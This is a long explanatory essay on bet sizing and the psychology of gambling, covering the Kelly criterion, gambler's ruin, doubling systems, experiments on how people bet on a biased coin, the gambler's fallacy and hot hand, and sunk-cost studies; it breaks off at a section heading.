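For a coin that wins 60% of the time at even odds, b is 1 and the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. For the $1 bet, b is 1.5, because a win returns $2.50, including the stake, and the fraction is 0.5 − 0.5/1.5, or about 17%.

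The average gain per dollar staked, pb − q, is the bettor's edge, and the Kelly fraction is this edge divided by the odds. The Kelly stakes on two bets with the same edge can therefore be very different. In one of Ziemba's examples, every bet gains 14 cents per dollar on average. A Kelly bettor stakes 14% of her bankroll on the one that wins 57% of the time at even odds, but only 2.8% on the one that wins 19% of the time at 5 to 1. In a more extreme case, Ziemba cites a calculation in which lottery tickets with unpopular numbers gain 82.7 cents per dollar on average. A Kelly bettor with $10 million should still buy only 65 one-dollar tickets, because most of that gain comes from prizes she will almost certainly never win.

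Past results do not appear in the formula. With $25 and the 60/40 coin, she should stake $5. If she loses, she has $20 and should stake $4, and if she wins, she has $30 and should stake $6. In the original game, a Kelly bettor who could choose her stake would bet $3.33 out of $20 and $2.33 out of $14. The fixed $1 stake is more cautious as long as she has more than $6.

All this assumes that she knows the odds. The player who suspected a biased coin put the chance of tails at 48% before the first toss and at 40.9% after six losses. Her Kelly fraction for the next bet falls from 13% to 1.5%, and she applies it to a smaller bankroll.

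### How a good bet can ruin a player

On the 60/40 coin, a player who stakes 40% of her bankroll each time is betting twice the Kelly fraction. Suppose she flips ten times and wins six, the expected number. Her $25 becomes 25 × 1.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ = $24.40, so she has lost money on a favourable bet without any bad luck. If she had staked 20% each time, she would have $30.58.

The gap between the average result and the typical one widens as the game goes on. These are the balances after 100 flips, starting from $25:

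| Share staked on each flip | Average balance | Median balance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $68 | $60 |
| 10% | $181 | $113 |
| 20% | $1,263 | $187 |
| 40% | about $55,000 | $20 |
| 60% | about $2.1 million | half a cent |

With a stake of 40% of the bankroll, the average bankroll grows by 8% a flip, while the median shrinks by about a quarter of a percent. The median starts to shrink once the stake passes 39%. The average keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky players win enormous sums. As *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* points out, someone who wanted only to maximise the average bankroll would bet everything every time.

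A player who always stakes a fraction of what she has left never reaches zero, as long as she can divide her money finely enough. If her stakes do not shrink after losses, she can go broke, a problem called gambler's ruin. Suppose she has enough money for n stakes and repeatedly bets a fixed amount at even money, winning each bet with probability p, where p is more than one half. The chance that she will eventually go broke is (q/p)ⁿ, where q = 1 − p.

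With $25 and a fixed stake of $5 on the 60/40 coin, the chance of ruin is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. A Kelly bettor also opens with $5 but drops to $4 after a loss. A player who stays at $5 after that loss has only four stakes left, and her chance of ruin rises to 20%. A second loss raises it to 30%. If she had staked $1 per bet from the start, her initial chance of ruin would have been about 1 in 25,000.

Someone who raises her stakes when she wins and never lowers them when she loses will eventually go broke, even if every bet is favourable. Suppose she always bets 20% of the highest balance she has reached. Five losses in a row at any point are then enough to bankrupt her. Such a run is certain to happen eventually, and with this coin the first one comes after 161 flips on average.

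### Doubling after each loss

Some gamblers raise their stakes because they have lost. In the betting system known as the martingale, the player doubles her stake after every loss, so that the first win recovers everything and leaves her one original stake ahead. Here is what happens during a losing run on the 60/40 coin to a player who doubles from $1 and to another who always stakes 20%:

| Losses in a row | Balance, staking 20% | Next stake | Balance, doubling | Next stake |
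|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $25 | $1 |
| 1 | $20.00 | $4.00 | $24 | $2 |
| 2 | $16.00 | $3.20 | $22 | $4 |
| 3 | $12.80 | $2.56 | $18 | $8 |
| 4 | $10.24 | $2.05 | $10 | $16 |

After four losses they have almost the same amount of money. The first player bets about $2 and carries on. The second needs to bet $16 but has only $10, so her system has failed. Her previous bet was already $8 out of $18, or 44% of her bankroll, which is too much to bet even on this coin.

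The chance of four losses in a row is only 2.6%, so doubling can seem to work for a while. But each success adds just $1. She needs six successes to reach $31, enough to cover a fifth stake, and the system has a 14% chance of failing before then.

She gains an average of 59 cents per attempt, entirely because the coin favours heads. She stakes $2.95 per attempt on average and earns 20 cents on each dollar, as she would with any other pattern of stakes on heads. With a fair coin, her average gain would be zero. On an American roulette wheel, a gambler with $63 can cover six bets that start at $1 and double after each loss. The gambler will win $1 about 98% of the time and lose the whole $63 about 2% of the time, which is an average loss of 36 cents per attempt.

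### Sixty-one players and a favourable coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people would play such a game with real money. They gave each of 61 participants $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Participants could bet any part of their balance, on heads or tails, at even odds, and would keep whatever they had at the end. They knew the payout was capped, but would learn the cap, $250, only when a bet could take them to it. Most participants were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms.

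Without the cap, a player who made 300 bets at the Kelly fraction would finish with $3.2 million on average and a median of $10,504. With the cap, Haghani and Dewey calculated from simulations that a player who always staked the same share of their money, anywhere from 10% to 20%, would have about a 95% chance of reaching $250. Staking 5% or 40% would lower the chance to about 70%.

Only 21% of the participants reached the cap, and 28% went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as finishing with less than $2. A third finished with less than they started with. The average payout was $91, while steady betting would have brought in nearly $240. Bad luck doesn't explain these results, since 59.6% of the 7,253 flips came up heads.

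Eighteen participants bet their entire balance on a single flip, which gave them a 40% chance of losing everything if they chose heads and 60% if they chose tails. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times, even though each dollar bet on tails loses 20 cents on average. Quite a few thought they should raise their stakes after losing, as in the doubling system. Others bet small fixed amounts. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did poorly.

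Comparing 21% with 95% somewhat exaggerates how badly participants played. The 95% figure depends on making close to the 300 flips that fitted into half an hour, but participants averaged 119, partly because some went bust or reached the cap early. A player who staked 20% would reach the cap within 119 flips roughly two-thirds of the time, still three times as often as the participants did.

The average stake was 15% of the player's balance. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, describe this as relatively close to the growth-maximising 20%, but note that stakes varied widely. The variation matters because someone who stakes nothing on half the flips and 40% on the other half averages 20%, yet her balance will typically shrink. Haghani and Dewey found that their participants bet erratically in this way, staking too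 little and then too much.

Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, offers a defence of the heavy bettors. They had money outside the game, so losing $25 would barely have changed their wealth. For a player with logarithmic utility, g dollars in the game and w dollars outside it, the best share to stake on a final flip of this coin is

0.2 × (1 + w/g),

up to a maximum of 100%. Someone with $25 in the game and $100 elsewhere should bet it all. Earlier in the game she should hold something back, because going broke would cost her the remaining favourable flips. With 25 flips to go and outside wealth a thousand times her stake, she should open with about 66%.

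However, Viswanathan assumes unlimited winnings, and the actual game capped them. A player rich enough to care only about her average payout could get almost $240 of a possible $250 by staking 10% to 20%. Larger bets could add very little to that, and she could lose most of it by going bust. Outside wealth doesn't explain the bets on tails either.

*Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing* (Atanasov, Dana and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people adjust their stakes correctly by letting 103 people bet on a coin whose known chance of heads varied. When the Kelly fraction rose by one percentage point, participants raised their stakes by only about a quarter of a point. They also adjusted too little for the size of their balance, staking a larger share of it when it was small than when it was large. Staking a larger share after losses increases the risk of ruin.

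Another 109 people saw the exact Kelly stake on the screen before each bet, for example a tip to put 9 cents on heads. Even so, they followed it only in part, changing their stakes by about two-thirds of a point for each one-point change in the Kelly fraction.

### Whether growth is the right goal

Haghani and Dewey treated the Kelly fraction as a useful rule of thumb, but acknowledged that it suits a bettor with logarithmic utility. Whether it suits anyone else has long been disputed. Samuelson, who had already attacked his colleague's reasoning about a hundred bets, argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971, reprinted in 2011) that maximising growth does not maximise expected utility, even approximately, for every utility function, however long the sequence. Some authorities had come to believe that it would if the sequence was long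 enough.

In letters to Ziemba, he explained the objection using three imaginary investors. Each can hold cash or put money into an asset that is equally likely to turn a dollar into $4 or 25 cents. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1/W, the function that Whelan used for a cautious bettor. Tom invests all his wealth, Dick invests half, and Harriet invests two-ninths. Each would choose the same share of wealth for one round or for a thousand, so all three invest fewer dollars after a loss.

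Dick is the Kelly investor. His wealth typically grows by 25% a round, against 18% for Harriet, and over enough rounds he will almost certainly end up richer than she does. Harriet still has no reason to copy him. To her, staking two-ninths of her wealth in a round is worth as much as a sure gain of 11%, while staking half, as Dick does, is worth only as much as holding cash, because bad outcomes weigh so heavily with her. The same is true over a thousand rounds, so by copying Dick she would give up everything the asset could offer her.

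In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), Samuelson conceded that a growth maximiser would end up richer than him "with odds that go to one", but he had different tastes for risk.

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson was right about the theory, but defends the Kelly strategy as a practical method for people who want growth and can tolerate large swings. In his simulation, an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with an average gain of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, full Kelly betting produced a median of $17,269 and multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but in the worst run it turned $1,000 into $18. Betting half the Kelly fraction produced a median of $8,043 and a hundredfold gain in only one run, but it made a profit in 954 runs, compared with 870 for full Kelly.

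Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, made a more general defence. With probability one, the Kelly investor will eventually be ahead of an investor who keeps to another fixed portfolio with a lower growth rate, and will stay ahead for ever. Markowitz thought it reasonable to call this doing better in the long run, but granted that someone with a finite life and bills to pay might choose differently.

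A player staking 20% on the 60/40 coin may take a long time to get ahead of one staking 10%. The chance of being ahead is about 70% after 100 flips and 94% after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that the wait can be especially long for risky investments such as many business ventures.

There is a good case for staking less than the Kelly fraction. A player with Harriet's utility should stake about 8% of her wealth on the $1 bet, roughly half the Kelly fraction. A player who has overestimated her chance of winning will also bet too much if she stakes the full Kelly fraction. Ziemba describes an investment that the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai expected to at least double with probability 80%, break even with probability 19% and lose everything with probability 1%. The Kelly fraction on those figures was 97.5%. Pabrai put in 10%, which seems wise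 because it would be hard to tell a 1% chance of losing everything from a 5% chance.

### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify maximising growth without appealing to people's preferences. Suppose a coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average of the two outcomes is a 5% gain. But over many tosses she will get about one tail for every head, and each pair multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Almost everyone who plays for long enough will lose nearly everything.

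This process is not ergodic, meaning that its average over time differs from its average over possible outcomes. Peters argues that a person lives through only one sequence of events, so she should maximise the growth of her wealth over time. If each bet multiplies her wealth, she should maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, which gives the Kelly fraction. If each bet adds or subtracts a fixed amount, she should maximise expected dollars. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters acknowledges that the first rule is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, though his reason for using it is different. An editorial quoted in *This 'fix' for economic theory changes everything from gambles to Ponzi schemes* (2019) accused economists of averaging over "many parallel states of the same individual".

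Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory needs no parallel states. It ranks probability distributions, even for a choice a person makes only once. They also give a case where growth seems to be the wrong goal. Someone has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Under process A, each round divides her wealth by 1,000, leaving her with a tiny fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies her wealth by 10, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance that it divides it by 10^200,000. B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of finishing with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it. But B has the lower average growth rate because its possible loss is so extreme.

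The example depends on having only three rounds. Over 100,000 rounds the disaster would almost certainly happen, and A would then leave her with more. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks A above B for the same reason. But an economist can respond by choosing a different utility function, whereas Peters's theory allows only one for this kind of process.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, raises the more practical difficulty that people spend money throughout their lives as well as accumulating it. Toda describes someone who earns, spends and invests in youth, middle age and retirement, and notes that economists can use standard theory to calculate a plan for her, while Peters's approach had so far offered none. Toda also concedes that the argument that growth maximisation suits only logarithmic utility won't persuade Peters, because he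 rejects utility theory.

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 18 participants chose among gambles that either added to their wealth or multiplied it. As Peters predicted, they came close to maximising their expected wealth when gambles were additive and the expected logarithm of their wealth when gambles were multiplicative. Doctor and colleagues objected that participants could have been more cautious with multiplicative gambles just because the results are harder to foresee. They also thought the analysis treated each gamble as if it were the only one, although participants cared about their final payment.

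Skjold and colleagues, who include Peters, repeated the test with 58 participants and published their analysis plan in advance. They displayed each person's balance throughout to make the results of each gamble easier to follow. People were again more cautious when gambles multiplied their wealth, and the data strongly favoured Peters's model over one in which each person has a single fixed attitude to risk. The objection about final payments still partly applies, because participants were paid based on their balance at the end. The experiment also tested how people choose, while Samuelson's objection was about how they should choose.

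## The belief that a win is due

The Kelly fraction depends on the chance of winning the next bet, so a player who misjudges that chance will stake the wrong amount. Someone who thinks that six heads in a row have made tails more likely makes this mistake systematically. Psychologists have a good account of why people think this, which also explains why they sometimes expect a streak to continue.

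### The law of small numbers

The law of large numbers applies only to long series. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1971 that people expect short series to match the long-run average too, and named this belief the law of small numbers. In one of their questions, a city's eighth-graders have an average IQ of 100. A researcher picks 50 of them at random, and the first child tested has an IQ of 150. What average should the researcher expect for all 50?

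The other 49 should average 100, so the answer is 101. Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, reports that Abraham and Schulz asked 22 people this question in 1984, and that 13 answered 100 and only three answered 101. For the average to be 100, the other 49 children would have to make up for the first by averaging slightly under 99.

A series that balances this quickly cannot contain long streaks. Rapoport and Budescu asked people to imitate 150 tosses of a fair coin, or 150 draws from a shuffled pack of red and black cards. By Rabin's calculation, people repeated an outcome 46% of the time after it had come up once, 38% after two in a row, and 30% after three or more, when the correct figure is 50% in every case.

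Inventing a sequence differs from predicting one, and a wrong belief about a fair coin does no harm when every guess has the same chance of being right. In an unpublished experiment by Gold and Hester (1987), which Rabin describes, acting on the belief could lower a student's expected score. Students heard the results of a series of coin tosses, which the experimenters had secretly fixed in advance. After four reds in a row, each student could take 70 points or gamble on the next toss, winning 100 points if it showed their assigned colour and nothing otherwise. With a fair coin, the gamble is worth 50 points on average. Only 5 of the 29 students assigned red gambled, but 22 of the 30 assigned black did.

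Other students spent 24 minutes on word puzzles before the same toss. In that group, 14 of 32 gambled on red and 16 of 29 on black. They apparently thought the coin was less likely to correct itself after a rest. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports two more recent experiments with incentives, in which people's judgments of short sequences again fitted the law of small numbers.

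### Rabin's urn

Rabin turned the law into a mathematical model. In his model, a player knows that she will win half of her bets in the long run, but thinks of each result as a ball taken from an urn and not put back. If the urn starts with five winning balls and five losing ones, then after three losses it holds five winning balls and two losing ones, so she puts her chance of winning the next bet at 5/7, or 71%. The belief that a win is due is weaker with a larger urn and disappears with an infinitely large one.

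In the full model, the person imagines that someone refills the urn after every two draws. Rabin concedes that this assumption is highly artificial, but it keeps the calculations manageable and reflects how people expect balance even within short stretches of a long sequence.

In *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, Noor and Payró (2026) offer a newer theory, in which a person believes that the coin's bias shifts to pull the average back towards its true value. One of their examples is an urn that starts with one ball for heads and one for tails. After each draw, the person puts the ball back and adds one of the opposite kind. After three heads, the urn holds one ball for heads and four for tails, so tails seems 80% likely.

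### Why a streak can seem likely to continue

These examples assume that the person knows the odds. If she doesn't, the same belief can make her expect more of what she has just seen.

Rabin's example is a financial analyst who is equally likely to be bad, average or good. A bad analyst has a successful year a quarter of the time, an average one half of the time, and a good one three-quarters of the time. The chance of two successful years in a row is therefore 1/16 for a bad analyst, 4/16 for an average one and 9/16 for a good one. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who succeeds two years running is good with probability 9/14, or 64%.

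An observer who imagines an urn of four balls gets different figures. A bad analyst's urn has only one successful year, so two in a row are impossible. She puts the chance of two in a row at 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6 for an average analyst and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for a good one. She therefore thinks the analyst is good with probability 75%. Since a new urn begins in the third year, she puts the chance of another success at 69%, compared with 64% for someone who reasons correctly. She underestimates how often luck produces streaks, and so gives too much credit to skill.

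The player who was 90% sure the coin was fair would make the same mistake. If she imagined the flips as draws from ten-ball urns that were refilled after every two draws, the bet would seem unfavourable after six losses instead of seven.

Observers may even see differences in skill where there are none. If every analyst is average, a quarter will succeed two years running and a quarter will fail both years. Someone with four-ball urns in mind expects only a sixth to succeed twice and a sixth to fail twice, and so will conclude that some analysts are good and others bad.

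A longer record does not always correct the error. Suppose a coin lands tails only a quarter of the time, and a player with four-ball urns in mind starts out unsure whether its rate is a quarter, a half or three-quarters. Eventually, two flips that she treats as draws from the same urn will both land tails, which she thinks is impossible if the rate is a quarter. Another such pair will both land heads, which she thinks is impossible if the rate is three-quarters. She will conclude that the coin is fair and keep making the $1 bet, losing an average of 37.5 cents each time. The four-ball urn is an extreme case. In Noor and Payró's theory, a person never rules out the coin's true bias, however long she watches, but she may never become sure of it.

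The same person can also expect a reversal at one point and a continuation at another. In *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, Rabin and Vayanos (2010) model an investor who believes that luck reverses and that a fund's quality may change with its managers. After a few good results, she expects a bad one. If the good results continue, she becomes more confident that the fund has hired better managers, and once the streak is long she expects it to continue.

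### The coin and the player's luck

A gambler who has correctly called three tosses, all heads, may believe both that the coin is due to land tails and that she is on a winning streak. The second belief, that someone who has been succeeding is more likely than usual to succeed again, is called belief in the hot hand, a term from basketball.

Sundali and Croson (2006), in *Biases in casino betting*, looked for both beliefs in 18 hours of security video from a roulette table in Reno, Nevada, covering 904 spins and 139 players. For the 93 players who had placed enough bets to analyse, the researchers estimated how bets on a number changed once it had come up more often than expected. Forty-eight became less likely to bet on it, as the gambler's fallacy predicts, and 45 became more likely. Bets on colours were less balanced. Noor and Payró cite an earlier paper by Croson and Sundali (2005), based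 on the same tapes, which found that over 65% of players bet against a colour after it had come up five times in a row.

To test for beliefs about personal luck, Sundali and Croson compared how many numbers each player bet on after winning and after losing. Sixty-two players bet on more numbers after a win, and 32 bet on fewer. This behaviour was related to how players treated numbers that had come up often. Of 89 players whom the researchers could classify on both measures, 42 avoided those numbers and bet on more numbers after a win, while 32 favoured them and bet on fewer after a win. However, a player who has just won also has more chips, which might be reason enough to bet on more numbers.

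Ball (2012), in *Not all streaks are the same*, dealt with this problem by arranging runs of wins and losses to occur when students were ahead, behind or roughly even. The students bet between 10 and 50 cents on simulated coin tosses. After allowing for how much money they had, Ball found that 22 of the 59 students tended to bet more after runs of wins and only seven after runs of losses.

In the $1 game, a run of heads is also a run of losses, which may make the gambler's fallacy more tempting. In *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler's Fallacy*, Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki asked people to guess whether the next roll of two dice would have an odd or even total. After four even totals in a row, 32 of the 36 people who had just guessed wrong at least twice running predicted an odd total. Only 12 of the 25 people with no recent run of right or wrong guesses did. But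 the people who guessed wrong during the run of even totals were already guessing odd. Many of them may have expected a reversal before they guessed wrong, so the comparison doesn't prove that wrong guesses caused that expectation.

### Lotteries, loans and asylum cases

Every number in a lottery has the same chance of winning, so players' choices show what they think of recent results. Rabin reports that Clotfelter and Cook (1993) studied a daily Maryland lottery in which players picked a three-digit number. They compared the bets on 52 winning numbers, drawn in the spring of 1988, before and after each one won. Three days after a win, the typical number attracted only 64% as many bets as before. This rose to 79% after four weeks and 93% after twelve.

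Maryland paid a fixed prize, so avoiding recent winning numbers cost players nothing. New Jersey divided a share of each day's bets among the winners, so unpopular numbers paid more. Terrell (1994) found that numbers which had not won for at least eight weeks paid $260 on average. Numbers that had won within the past week paid $349, which implies that about 25% fewer people than usual had bet on them. Only eight numbers in the sample repeated that soon, but the pattern was similar for numbers that repeated in the second week. Players who avoided recent winning numbers gave up the larger prizes, though even those were too small to make a 50-cent ticket a good bet.

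The opposite pattern also occurs. In the lottery market that Kong, Granic and colleagues (2019) studied, numbers that had won tended to attract a larger share of later bets.

People who judge cases one after another may also expect the right answers to alternate. In a field experiment by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), summarised by Noor and Payró, loan officers were more likely to reject an application if they had just accepted one, and vice versa. In some versions of the experiment, this led to mistakes in up to 9% of decisions. US asylum judges showed a similar tendency. Decision-makers might also alternate because they compare each applicant with the last one or try to keep to a rough quota.

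### Online bettors and their streaks

The largest set of betting records seems at first to show that luck really does persist. Xu, in *A Study on Cognitive Biases in Gambling*, describes research with Nigel Harvey on 565,915 sports bets that 776 customers of an online betting company made in 2010. Overall, 48% of the bets in pounds won, but the share depended heavily on what had gone before:

| Length of streak | Next bet won, after wins | Next bet won, after losses |
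|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 47% |
| 2 | 57% | 40% |
| 3 | 67% | 32% |
| 4 | 72% | 27% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 76% | 23% |

People with long winning streaks won more often because they were making safer bets, but their returns were no better than other customers'. After six wins the median bet was at odds of 0.15 to 1, so a winning £1 stake earned only 15 pence. After six losses it was at 6 to 1. Xu and Harvey concluded that bettors expected their luck to turn. Streaks continued because winners switched to safer bets and losers to riskier ones.

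Demaree, Weaver and Juergensen (2015), in *A fallacious "Gambler's Fallacy"?*, disputed this. According to Xu, they argued that people on winning streaks may have been making safe bets before the streak began. At fair odds, someone who always bets at 0.15 to 1 has a 43% chance of winning any given six bets in a row, compared with 1.6% for someone who always bets at even money. The bets that follow six wins will therefore come mainly from people who prefer favourites.

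Xu replied that customers with longer streaks did not choose safer or riskier odds than others over the whole year, and that individual customers chose safer odds after longer winning streaks. This answers the objection that some people are always more cautious than others. It does not rule out that a person backs favourites one week and outsiders the next, and has most of their winning streaks in the first week.

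Xu avoided this problem with an experiment that assigned streaks at random. In an online roulette game, 4,712 people played four ordinary rounds, after which the program made them either win or lose nine times in a row. The streaks did not affect the odds they chose. They were playing with imaginary money for a small chance of a prize, and Xu suggests that people may approach roulette differently from sports betting. Even so, the experiment weakens the case that a belief in reversals caused the streaks in the betting records. Someone might also choose long odds after a loss in the hope of recovering everything with a single win.

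### Three tosses of a coin

Someone who paid attention to real coin tosses should eventually notice that heads follows heads half of the time. But there is a natural way of keeping count that gives a different answer. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, consider a person who tosses a fair coin three times and works out the share of heads among the tosses that came straight after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences:

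| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the six sequences that have a toss following a head, the shares of heads among those tosses add up to 2½, so the average share is 5/12, or about 42%. Yet four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads, which is the expected half. The average share is below half because it gives each sequence equal weight, and heads that follow heads are bunched together in a few sequences.

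Miller and Sanjurjo proved that in any finite series of at least three tosses, the average share of heads right after a streak of heads is below the true probability of heads. The gap can be large after longer streaks. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected share of heads right after five or more heads in a row is 35%.

This could badly mislead a gambler. Suppose he watches many three-toss games and bets a dollar on tails, at even money, after every head. In half of the games where he bets, he wins every bet, and his average success rate per game is 58%. But he makes no money on average, because he places more bets in the games that go badly. If he remembers how each game went but not how many bets he made in it, he will think his system works. In *How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) show in a model that a person who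 learns this way will keep believing in reversals however many sequences he sees.

Farmer, Warren and Hahn's *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?* discusses a related suggestion by Hahn and Warren (2009) that the belief is understandable given how few random events people can attend to and remember. In a game of twenty coin tosses, three heads followed by a tail appears at least once 75% of the time, but four heads in a row appears only 48% of the time. Both patterns occur equally often on average, but runs of four heads can overlap, so they are concentrated in fewer games.

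These results may help explain why the belief survives experience, but they do not make it correct, because they concern averages over completed sequences and a player bets on one toss at a time. Mistaken counting is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rabin cites an experiment by Kareev (1992) in which second-graders, who had presumably seen fewer coin tosses than college students, switched between heads and tails more often when inventing a sequence of ten (65% of the time, compared with 57%).

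The same calculation has changed what researchers think of the hot hand in basketball. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each. The players hit 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. But a player with a constant 50% chance would on average shoot about 8 percentage points worse after such a run of hits than after a run of misses, for the same reason that three tosses give 5/12. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, the average advantage after hits was 13 points, which was statistically significant. A shooter's form can vary, so a streak may be evidence of a better chance on the next shot, but a streak of correct calls on a fair coin is not, because the chance of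 calling the next toss correctly is always 50%.

### What the belief costs in a favourable game

The ten-ball urn shows how the belief would distort decisions about the $1 bet. The true average gain is always 25 cents, and the Kelly fraction is always 17%. These are the figures for a player who believes in the urn:

| Results so far | Believed chance of winning | Apparent average gain | Share of bankroll to stake |
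|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses | 71% | 79 cents | 52% |
| Two losses | 63% | 56 cents | 38% |
| One loss | 56% | 39 cents | 26% |
| None | 50% | 25 cents | 17% |
| One win | 44% | 11 cents | 7% |
| Two wins | 38% | −6 cents | 0% |

When the stake is fixed at $1, the belief does harm only after wins. After two wins, the player refuses a good bet. If the experimenter tosses the coin only when the player bets, she will never see the losses she is waiting for and may never return to the game. A player who leaves for this reason after winning the first two rounds gives up $4.50 on average over the remaining eighteen.

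The belief is more dangerous after losses if she can choose her stake, because she would make her largest bets when she had the least money, based only on the order of earlier results. Staking 52% of her bankroll is three times the Kelly fraction, and one win and one loss at that stake leave her with 15% less than she started with.

Relatively few people seem to raise their stakes after losing. Most of Ball's students who reacted consistently to streaks staked more after wins. Among Xu's sports bettors, the median stake was £14 overall, £20.45 after two wins and £10 after two losses. Bettors may stake more after winning because they believe in a hot hand, or just because they have more money in their accounts. The belief that a win is due is likewise only one possible reason for raising stakes after losing.

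The belief can also lead someone to bet on the wrong side. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the imaginary urn would hold six balls for heads and four for tails. After three heads, it would have three balls left for heads and four for tails, so tails would seem the better bet. This may be why many of Haghani and Dewey's participants bet on tails.

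## Sunk costs: the experiments and the dispute over their rationality

A player who knows that no win is due may still keep betting because she wants her six dollars back. For fifty years, psychologists have tested how strongly money that people cannot recover influences what they do next. Early experiments suggested a strong and general tendency to carry on, but later ones with real money have often found a small effect or none. Some philosophers and economists also argue that carrying on because of past costs is not always a mistake.

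### Theatre tickets, an aeroplane and two ski trips

In the best-known field experiment, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a 1982–83 season ticket at the Ohio University Theater either the normal price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. The seller said the discounts were part of a promotion. Buyers had asked for a ticket before they heard the price, so the keenest theatregoers could not have sorted themselves into the full-price group. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had come as couples, and relied on colour-coded stubs to count how many tickets the other 54 used.

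Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Arkes and Blumer concluded that the higher price had kept people coming to the theatre for about six months.

The result is more fragile than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than twenty people. The full-price group differed significantly from the others only in the first half of the season, and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount did. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that people may have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays, which would have given them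 a reason to attend more often that was unrelated to the money they had spent.

The questionnaires produced larger differences. In the original version of the story about a plane invisible to radar, the company had already put money into the project, and 41 of 48 students chose to spend the last $1 million on finishing it. When the company had spent nothing and could build the plane for $1 million, only 10 of 60 chose to do so. The second group may have expected a $1 million plane to be a poor one, so Arkes and Blumer gave another 60 students a version in which it would cost $10 million, and again 10 chose to build it.

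A question about ski trips is harder to interpret. Sixty-one students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a weekend in Michigan and a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin, then found that both were for the same weekend. They could not return or sell either ticket, and they were told they would enjoy Wisconsin more. Thirty-three chose Michigan. Another 86 students imagined winning a free choice between the two trips in a radio contest, and 44 chose Michigan. The split was almost the same although the second group imagined paying nothing, so many of the first group may have chosen Michigan because a $100 trip sounded better, despite being told they would prefer Wisconsin.

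Arkes and Blumer also gave the ski question to 61 students on an economics course whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that term. Twenty of them chose Michigan, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never studied economics.

### Responsibility for the first decision

The plane story compares a company that has spent money with one that has not. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) kept the spending the same and varied who had decided on it. Participants imagined working for a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two product lines should receive $10 million for development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line either became profitable or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines.

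Participants gave far more money to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves. This tendency to put more into a failing course of action became known as escalation of commitment. Sunk money alone can't explain the difference, because the company had spent the same amount in both cases.

The finding has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's story to Polish speakers and analysed the answers of 365 people, about 50% more than in the original experiment. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing better, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice. However, Staw had asked those who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it would confuse the effect of responsibility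 with the effect of thinking harder about the decision. But defending a choice in writing may help make people feel responsible for it.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, repeated the basic design using the methods of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the initial investment themselves. The player in the coin game meets both conditions, since she chose to make the bets and paid for them.

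### Waste, self-justification and open accounts

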